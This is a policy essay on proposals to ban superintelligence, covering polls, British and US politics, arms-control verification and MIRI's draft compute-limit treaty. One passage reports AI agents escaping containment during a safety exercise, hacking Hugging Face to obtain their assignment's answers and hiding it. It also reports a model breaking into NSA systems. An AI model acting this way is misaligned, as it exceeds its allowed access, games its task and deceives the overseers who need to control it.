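The experts who might bring about agreement are divided. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most respected researchers in the field, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Miotti, whose group ControlAI campaigns for a ban, stresses the political range of the statement's supporters,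 who include Susan Rice, a Democratic national security adviser, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Signing was easy for most of these people, who had no superintelligence project to give up. The statement also leaves open the hard questions of who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus and what would happen to a country that kept developing superintelligence.

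Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton in 2018, rejects the whole idea. He told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S.", and has compared regulating superintelligence now to regulating near-supersonic flights across the Atlantic in 1925. He argues that language models lack the understanding of the world and the planning ability that real intelligence needs, and that engineers can design later systems to obey fixed goals and limits. His claim about language models looks weaker now that AI systems complete research tasks that take people days. He may be right about later systems, but nobody has yet shown how to make a system much more capable than people obey such goals and limits. LeCun has also accused the leading companies of using safety fears to shut out competitors, which is a reasonable suspicion about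 any rule they help to write.

Staff at those companies have asked for something short of a ban. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Unlike Berg and his colleagues, they didn't announce that they would stop. They asked for government help to make slowing down possible, which suggests that many of them see the problem as a lack of trust between competitors.

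Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law requiring the leading American companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The law would also let the government block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

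A law like this would solve the trust problem among American companies, because each would know that its rivals had to wait too, but it would not bind Chinese ones. Early in December the best Chinese open-weight model was about 93 days behind the leading private models, so a 90-day wait could use up most of the American companies' lead. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

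Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% risk is above the 1 in 11 threshold in the two-state game. A company whose CEO believes this can still have a reason to race if the CEO expects others to race. It may also value winning at much more than 10.

### What the public wants

In polls, Americans say they are worried about AI and would like it to slow down. Whether they want a ban depends heavily on the alternatives the pollster offers. The clearest evidence comes from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey on 10 and 11 June in which 1,007 likely voters had to choose between two policies at a time. The institute summarizes the results in *The AI Safety Majority*.

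| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% for standards |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |

Support for a ban rose from 21% to 63% when the alternative changed from safety standards to no rules at all, so campaigners for a ban and their opponents could each accurately cite a result from this survey that supports their side.

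Other polls fit the same pattern. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found that 64% of adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. That condition makes agreement easy, since few people would say they want an unsafe technology. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for the American bill in September. But the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, was that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards.

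Polls that ask about superintelligence by name also find opposition. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October that over half of American voters opposed companies building it. But people can oppose something without wanting to make it a crime, and most have never had to weigh a ban against a new cancer drug or China taking the lead in AI. The public would probably accept a ban if politicians agreed on one, but there is less evidence that voters would force one on politicians who didn't want it.

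### Britain's refusal

Britain has gone further than most countries in debating a ban, largely because of the campaign group ControlAI. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that the group started with no contacts in Parliament, and that two House of Lords debates on superintelligence and extinction risk followed its campaign. In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, led a Lords debate on whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026).

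On 11 September, three days after Sobel introduced the bill on superintelligence, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They asked him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. Stan reports that the signatories came from parties that agree on little else, and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They made up only about one in twenty members of the two houses.

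The government had already refused, telling Figueiredo that the bill wasn't the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures on threats to national security. In October the AI minister asked for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), Breese described ministers as struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

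The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, on 13 November, but MPs do not seem to have debated it. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes a debate six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Bills that backbenchers introduce this way can be debated on only a few Fridays a year, after other bills, and many run out of time.

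Burnham's tone changed on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and keep humans in control of AI. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact" that he hopes the G20 will agree to: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors.

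None of the four guardrails is a ban. Read literally, a rule that humans must always keep control would forbid building a system that nobody knows how to control, which is much of what the campaigners want. But the guardrails describe how companies should develop powerful AI, so they assume that development will continue. A British ban would reach few of the leading developers anyway. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google could move the work to California.

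### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

The American government opposes an international ban. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) gives FLI's account of the UN General Assembly's opening week in September. On Monday, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better incident reporting.

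The declaration has the same weakness as the nuclear ban treaty, because neither Finland nor Norway has a company near the frontier of AI development. The Security Council can bind every state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

In Congress, support for a ban comes mainly from the left. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose banning superintelligence outright. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives want a ban to be a priority for Democratic presidential candidates. Bannon's support for the Statement suggests that some of the populist right could join them. But the bill would need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

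Beijing's position is harder to read. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026), a thin source, quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in reply to an essay by Amodei. It also reports that President Xi Jinping said AI would "always remain under human control". Xi may have meant this as a commitment or as a prediction that there is nothing to fear. In the two-state game, these two readings lead to opposite results, because a leader who is sure of keeping control has little reason to stop.

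China has agreed to a narrow limit on AI before. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much, since no general wanted to hand over the decision. China has also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation that would focus on sharing the technology as well as governing it. Washington has not asked Beijing to discuss a ban. These two steps suggest that Beijing would discuss one if asked, but they don't show that it would accept one.

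### Whether alarming events change minds

Many people who want a ban expect that a frightening accident will eventually persuade governments to support one. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) looked at six areas in which protesters tried to restrain a technology and found that "warning shots" such as the Fukushima meltdown and the discovery of the ozone hole often helped. Harrison guesses that protests raised the chance of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. Harrison, who had taken part in AI protests, spent only a few hours on each case, so these figures are rough.

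The responses to the 2011 Fukushima accident illustrate how much depends on preparation. France kept its reactors, while Germany returned to phasing out nuclear power. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, so the government could bring back a plan it had recently weakened.

AI had its own alarming events in the summer of 2026. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios. The British minister for AI told Parliament that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had reported incidents too (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

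The incidents don't appear to have had a large effect on public opinion. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported in October that 64% of Americans held that view. But well before the incidents, the same share had told FLI's pollsters they wanted an immediate pause. The two polls asked different questions, so they can't rule out a shift, but most Americans were already uneasy about AI before anything went badly wrong.

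The effect on politicians is easier to see. Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack when announcing the American bill. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham gave several reasons for speaking out. The AI Security Institute had warned that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, and some people at the leading companies had told him that intervention was needed. Organisations had also reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He still didn't back a ban. The events moved AI up his agenda and made him want stronger safeguards, which is also what most voters say they want.

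An alarming event can even push governments away from a ban. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the US National Security Agency, as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The Trump administration responded with voluntary reviews of new models, and later barred foreigners from using Mythos and a weaker version of it. Officials had learned that the technology was dangerous, but also that it was an extraordinary weapon to have. In the two-state game, if such an event doubled the value leaders put on winning from 10 to 20, they would race alone at any risk below about 17%, instead of 9%.

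## How compliance is checked

In the two-state game, a state that fears superintelligence holds back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Verification, which means checking whether others are keeping to an agreement, can provide some of that confidence. But inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also weaken the inspected state by revealing its secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off and argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control.

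### Ways of finding out

Governments can use satellites and spies without permission from the state they are watching. These methods work best on things that are large, slow to build and hard to mistake for anything else, and they reveal little about what happens inside a building. Between the world wars, governments relied on spying and press reports to check limits on battleships, which took years to build, usually in the open. They later used satellites to check limits on missiles in fixed silos.

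A treaty can also require each party to declare its stocks and facilities. A state that means to cheat will leave things out, so a declaration proves little by itself, but it gives other states a list to check. If a satellite finds a weapons plant that the state didn't declare, the omission is itself a violation.

Routine inspections check that declared sites contain what the state says they do. A careful cheat will do the forbidden work at an undeclared site, so some treaties add surprise inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on another party's territory. The inspected state can't refuse, though it may cover up equipment and log off computers to protect unrelated secrets. In the convention's first 25 years, no party asked for one. An accuser would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and the accused state might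 demand an inspection in return.

Whistleblowers can reveal what all the other methods miss. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected because of a family dispute. Nobody can plan for a defection like that, but a treaty can make whistleblowing more likely by protecting people who come forward.

### When a deal works without inspections

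Coe and Vaynman, both political scientists, ask why states refuse inspections that could make arms deals possible. Arming is expensive, so two rivals should both prefer a deal that preserves the balance of power and saves money. The usual explanation for why they don't make one is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it.

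In their model, two states bargain over a prize worth 1 in every period. One of them could arm, and the other watches. Each period, the watching state either proposes how to share the prize or takes a costly step, such as going to war or building more weapons of its own. The state that could arm decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to arm in secret. Under a deal, the watching state offers better terms in return for restraint. If it detects cheating, it withdraws them, and the two go back to arming or fighting.

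Without inspections, a deal is possible if, and only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor: the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret arming succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
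| S | Surplus: how much better off the two states are, taken together, with a deal | 1 |
| G | Gain from arming: what a successful cheat gets, minus what it would get if caught | 3 |
| k | Cost of one period of arming | 0.05 |

With these numbers, the right side is 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 − 0.05, or 0.22. The left side is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.09 + 0.81τ. The deal therefore holds if τ is at least 0.13 ÷ 0.81, or about 0.16. This means the watching state needs at least about a 16% chance of detecting each period of cheating.

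That is surprisingly low. At 16%, a state that kept trying would succeed before anyone caught it about 41% of the time. The deal still holds because a cheating state has to pay for the programme, wait several periods for a result, and give up the deal's rewards whether it succeeds or gets caught.

The chance of detection that the watching state needs depends heavily on the technology. If secret arming is twice as likely to succeed in each period, the state needs a 43% chance. If the gain from arming doubles instead, it needs 49%, and if the gain triples, 83%. Doubling the surplus lowers the figure to about 2%. A state that expected superintelligence to arrive quickly and give its owner a decisive advantage would therefore need very good detection, unless both sides also thought they had a great deal to lose without an agreement.

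### How inspections can wreck a deal

If spying isn't good enough, the two states can let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman show that this adds a second condition. The states' combined gains from abandoning the deal must not exceed what they have to share.

In the same invented example, a prize of 1 in every period, discounted at 0.9, is worth 10 in total. Suppose that without inspections, the inspecting state would expect to get 8.5 from a conflict and the other state 0.5, with the remaining 1 destroyed. The other state could expel the inspectors and arm openly. It would then have a 10% chance of getting 3.5 and a 90% chance of falling back to 0.5, so this option is worth about 0.74 to it after the cost of arming. The deal has to give it at least that much, which leaves at most 9.26 for the inspecting state. If inspections reveal so much that the inspecting state expects more than 9.26 from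 a conflict, it will do better by attacking. The other state can foresee this and will keep the inspectors out.

| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Inspecting state's value from conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying only | 10% | 8.5 | Fails, because the deal needs 16% |
| Inspections of a few agreed sites | 30% | 8.6 | Holds, because the deal needs 19% |
| Inspections anywhere at any time | 95% | 9.5 | Fails, because attacking pays better |

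In the second row, the detection needed rises to 19% because the inspecting state has less to lose from a conflict, which shrinks the surplus from a deal.

The model implies that states could always make a deal if inspections gave away nothing useful to rivals, however tempting it was to cheat. This assumes that each period is short enough for the watching state to respond before its rival has armed very much, which is reasonable for battleships but may be wrong for superintelligence if recursive self-improvement is fast.

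### Evidence from three arms races

After the Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended, and it kept obstructing inspectors. To confirm that the programmes had stopped, inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces and to his Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes. But that office also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded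 in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is probably too strong, since a government already trying to remove Saddam might have found another reason to invade. But Iraq shows that a state with no banned weapons can have a good reason to keep inspectors out.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could count battleships, but they couldn't tell how quickly a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Inspections could have helped. Allied officials had supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought this had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any wider agreement. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how few weapons it had, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness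 of the cupboard". Britain had promised in 1925 to defend France against a German attack, and it feared that France would stop believing the promise if it knew how weak Britain was. So inspections can be damaging even when the inspectors come from a friendly country.

The Cold War produced the same conflict. In 1951 the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. Most later agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was an exception, because the missiles were small and their mobile launchers were hard to track by satellite. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled on narrower inspections. At one missile factory,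 for example, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

These three arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but they are only three cases, and Soviet records are scarce. Governments' public positions also don't reliably show what they feared. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman report that American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse. The missile treaty is also hard to interpret because relations between the two countries were improving, which might have produced a deal even without the sensor. The interwar case is the most convincing, because the same governments, in the same years, could agree on ships but not on aircraft.

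### Which technologies are hardest to check

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) extends the argument to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies. Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so the paper looks at two more specific features.

Checking compliance takes closer inspection when an outsider can't easily tell military use from civilian use. How easily they can tell depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. A warship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, while a military drone can look just like a commercial one.

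The second feature is how widely armies and industry use the technology. Wide use makes each inspection more dangerous to the state that allows it. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors at a drone factory might learn about many other weapons and products that use the same parts.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies on both features. Some changed over time, which gave them 29 episodes to compare.

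| Military and civilian versions | Range of uses | Episodes | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites | Agreements on both |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements in about half, with intrusive inspections or narrow rules |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Agreements on many, checked by spying or restricted inspections |
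| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, later satellites | Almost no agreements |

They call the last group the "dead zone". Satellites moved into it within about a decade. In 1967 states banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American intelligence was confident it could recognise one. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. The United States insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections would reveal too much. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 all failed.

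The two studies differ on why the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited long-range missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the missiles. In the early 1960s, military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, but by 1970 the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become much larger. Better satellites and the changes in missiles probably both helped, and a single case can't show which mattered more.

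The classification also involves a lot of judgement. The dead zone contains only five episodes, including one treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count that treaty in favour of their theory because nobody can verify it. That is a fair description of the treaty, but counting it as support makes the theory hard to disprove, since the lack of an agreement also counts as support.

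### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans developing, making and keeping biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. Trager (2022) explains in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that armies thought biological weapons were less useful than chemical ones, so checking compliance seemed less important.

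The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but it had no right to inspect the laboratory. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the programme's institutes, provided much better evidence when he defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

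Even this did not lead to inspections. According to a history of the Soviet programme cited by Coe and Vaynman, the United States passed up a chance in 1991 to set up a system for inspecting Russian laboratories, mainly to protect its own biodefence research. The United States also rejected a draft protocol on verification in 2001. In December 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told the parties that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

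Trager argues that a ban can matter even when states break it. Hardly any government now claims to have biological weapons, and scientists can't openly work on them, which probably limits what states achieve. He concedes that nobody can be very sure what would have happened without the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union, a large and determined state, was able to recruit thousands of scientists in secret, which is evidence against his argument.

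### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 with a full system of declarations and inspections, run by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its drafters also had to weigh inspectors' access against the protection of unrelated secrets. In 1984 the office of the US Secretary of Defense supported unimpeded access to all government-owned facilities, while the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that this would open unrelated secret sites to the Soviet Union. The rule that lets a state cover equipment during a challenge inspection is a compromise between these positions.

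By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared (OPCW, 2023). Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, since industry uses some of the same chemicals. They planned 200 such visits in 2025 and aim for 241 in 2027.

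The total covers only what states declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, but its government kept other weapons and used them. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) said that new evidence confirmed years of deliberate deception. The team set up in 2018 to identify the attackers could not enter Syria until February 2025, two months after President Bashar al-Assad was overthrown.

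More than 100 places may have been part of Syria's chemical weapons programme, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Checking them is difficult even when the government cooperates. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders that they had asked officials to keep in place, but the cylinders were gone. Officials said they had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed by a scrapyard. Inspectors did verify the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in August, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports. In July 2026 the parties restored Syria's voting rights, which they had suspended in 2021, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

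Other cases show how much the inspectors' powers depend on the parties. Laboratories have found CS, a tear gas that the convention forbids in warfare, in three sets of samples from the front line in Ukraine. Ukraine had asked the OPCW only to identify the chemical, so the inspectors did not investigate who had used it. States also don't have to accept routine inspections of their tear gas. There are allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, but the OPCW can't open an investigation on its own. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with the toxin epibatidine. They relied on their own analysis of samples from his body, not on an international inspection.

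The chemical convention has a much better record than the biological one, but inspections are only part of the reason. Many states already wanted to get rid of their ageing chemical weapons, and the Cold War had ended. The clearest difference is how quickly others found out about cheating. The OPCW reported gaps in Syria's declaration from 2014 onwards, while the Soviet biological programme stayed largely hidden for more than 15 years. But exposure didn't stop Syria from using gas. Inspectors could report the cheating, but other governments still had to decide how to respond.

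### Why AI may be in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect military and civilian systems to look alike from the outside, with any sign of a system's purpose contained in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. AI will also be part of so many weapons and products that a state would fear inspections revealing far more than whether it was complying. They therefore think that international controls on military AI will fail even if governments come to agree on the dangers.

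This forecast is about limiting military AI while leaving civilian AI alone. A ban on superintelligence would apply to both companies and armies, so inspectors would not have to work out whether a system was military. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have made their armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but that would have been an enormous sacrifice. If only superintelligence were banned, inspectors would still have to distinguish it from AI that remained legal.

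A broader ban does not reduce the risk that inspections will expose secrets. A data centre that inspectors suspect of training a forbidden model might also hold a company's trade secrets or an army's plans. The United States and China each have reason to think the other would use inspections for spying.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could regulate what others do with AI instead of what they build, because harmful acts are easier to observe. They acknowledge that this means responding only after the damage is done. That could be tolerable for cyberattacks, but not for a permanent loss of control.

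Coe and Vaynman offer two reasons for hope. A neutral body could carry out the inspections and report only whether a state was complying, though both sides would have to believe that neither could infiltrate it, and the CIA's use of the inspectors in Iraq is a bad precedent. Better sensors could also reduce how much inspectors need to see, as one did at the missile factory. For AI, the equivalent would be a way to show that a group of chips was not training a forbidden model, while keeping the chips' other work secret.

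## Checking compliance with a limit on AI development

Most proposals for checking a limit on AI start with the chips used to train models, because those needed for a leading model fill large buildings, while a finished model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. Governments would find the existing chips, keep track of new ones and monitor how all of them are used.

### Why proposals watch chips

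*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models. Training a leading model uses a lot of electricity at a physical site, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and people can count computing operations.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. Besides TSMC's dominance in manufacturing, Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and that two or three companies make most of the fast memory they need. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an early version of MIRI's draft agreement, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories made all the main processors, so inspectors could track the chips that left them. But China is building its own chip industry, so inspectors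 would need access to Chinese factories too.

Large data centres are hard to hide. One Nvidia H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them draws as much power as a town. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

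### What the MIRI draft would limit

MIRI has published several versions of its draft treaty. An earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. That version would have created a new international agency, overseen by a council of 15 states. The November 2025 version by Scher and colleagues gives control to a council that starts with only the United States and China, supported by a technical body. It appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

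Both versions limit training by the number of operations it takes.

| Size of the training run | Rule in the November 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from approved exceptions |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that existed before the agreement | Forbidden |

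These limits are low. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the limit slightly below the compute used for models near the frontier in August 2025, to leave a margin for error and for better algorithms.

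People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. The limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from making these models much more capable.

A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show inspectors its code and training data. It could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause if the model developed worrying abilities. The body could also make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, even above the main limit.

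### How the draft would control chips

The rules on chips apply to any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few individuals own that much, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares it to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. Scher's earlier talk set the threshold at eight H100s.

The number 16 comes from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip runs at half its top speed in a low-precision number format, which gives about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen chips would then take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, the main limit. Someone with a cluster just small enough to escape the rules could therefore do a little training without supervision, but could not break the main limit quickly.

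Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, list their chips and put them in monitored sites. Big data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Smaller clusters would move to shared sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Countries would update their lists every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

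The deadline looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find the large data centres within days or weeks, but concede that moving the smaller clusters could take longer because the monitored sites might need new buildings.

Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing, using cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and records of each job. If they couldn't rule out forbidden work, the operator would have to switch the chips off. This rule would let an agreement begin before anyone has perfected the technology for checking it, since inspectors can easily confirm that a chip has no power. But if the checks were poor, people could lose many of the AI services the draft is supposed to preserve.

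### Limits on research

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms could produce a more capable model without any extra chips. It covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training across scattered sites or getting round the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

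The technical body would decide which of this work to forbid and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal.

American and Chinese officials could check compliance by interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. This is easier because few people do the most important work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. A wider search would cover many more people, since around 70,000 attend the top AI conferences and the main chip companies employ about a million.

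### Who could order an inspection

A country that suspected a secret data centre could request an inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve it by consensus, so while the United States and China are the only members, either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The earlier treaty draft required only a majority of the 15 council members.

Refusing an inspection would look suspicious, and both countries would still have their own spies and satellites. The November draft requires the technical body to give both governments everything it learns, including inspection results. That makes it harder for either country to hide a violation, but it also puts each country's secrets at greater risk. Under the earlier draft, the agency would have kept information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. A government worried about inspectors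 exposing its secrets might prefer the older rule on information, while one worried about cheating would prefer the older rule on inspections.

### What the drafters are unsure about

Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study. They believe the draft would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they warn that progress in AI could make it less effective.

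In his talk, Scher named the parts of the verification plan he trusted least. He said that small data centres would be hard to find and that methods for checking what chips do were at an early stage. He described the plan for verifying the research ban as a "kitchen sink approach", in which inspectors try many methods and hope they work together.

He also warned that an agreement might come too late. Tracking a few thousand researchers helps only while people do most of the research. If AI systems did most of it, inspectors would have to find out what existing models were working on, which is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable enough for this to be a problem.

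That assumption no longer looks safe, because AI systems now do so much of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision. Under the draft's training rules, the company could keep running those systems on monitored chips. A sensor that distinguishes training from ordinary use would report nothing wrong, even if the models were designing better training algorithms. Inspectors could look for such work in records of what users ask the models to do, but those records would also contain companies' plans and private conversations. An agreement written now would probably need to restrict some uses of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

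### Which methods are ready

Governments today have few independent ways to check how much compute a developer used to train a model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but Ansari finds that the Act relies on figures from the developers themselves. American reporting rules, which the government revoked in January 2025, also relied on developers' figures.

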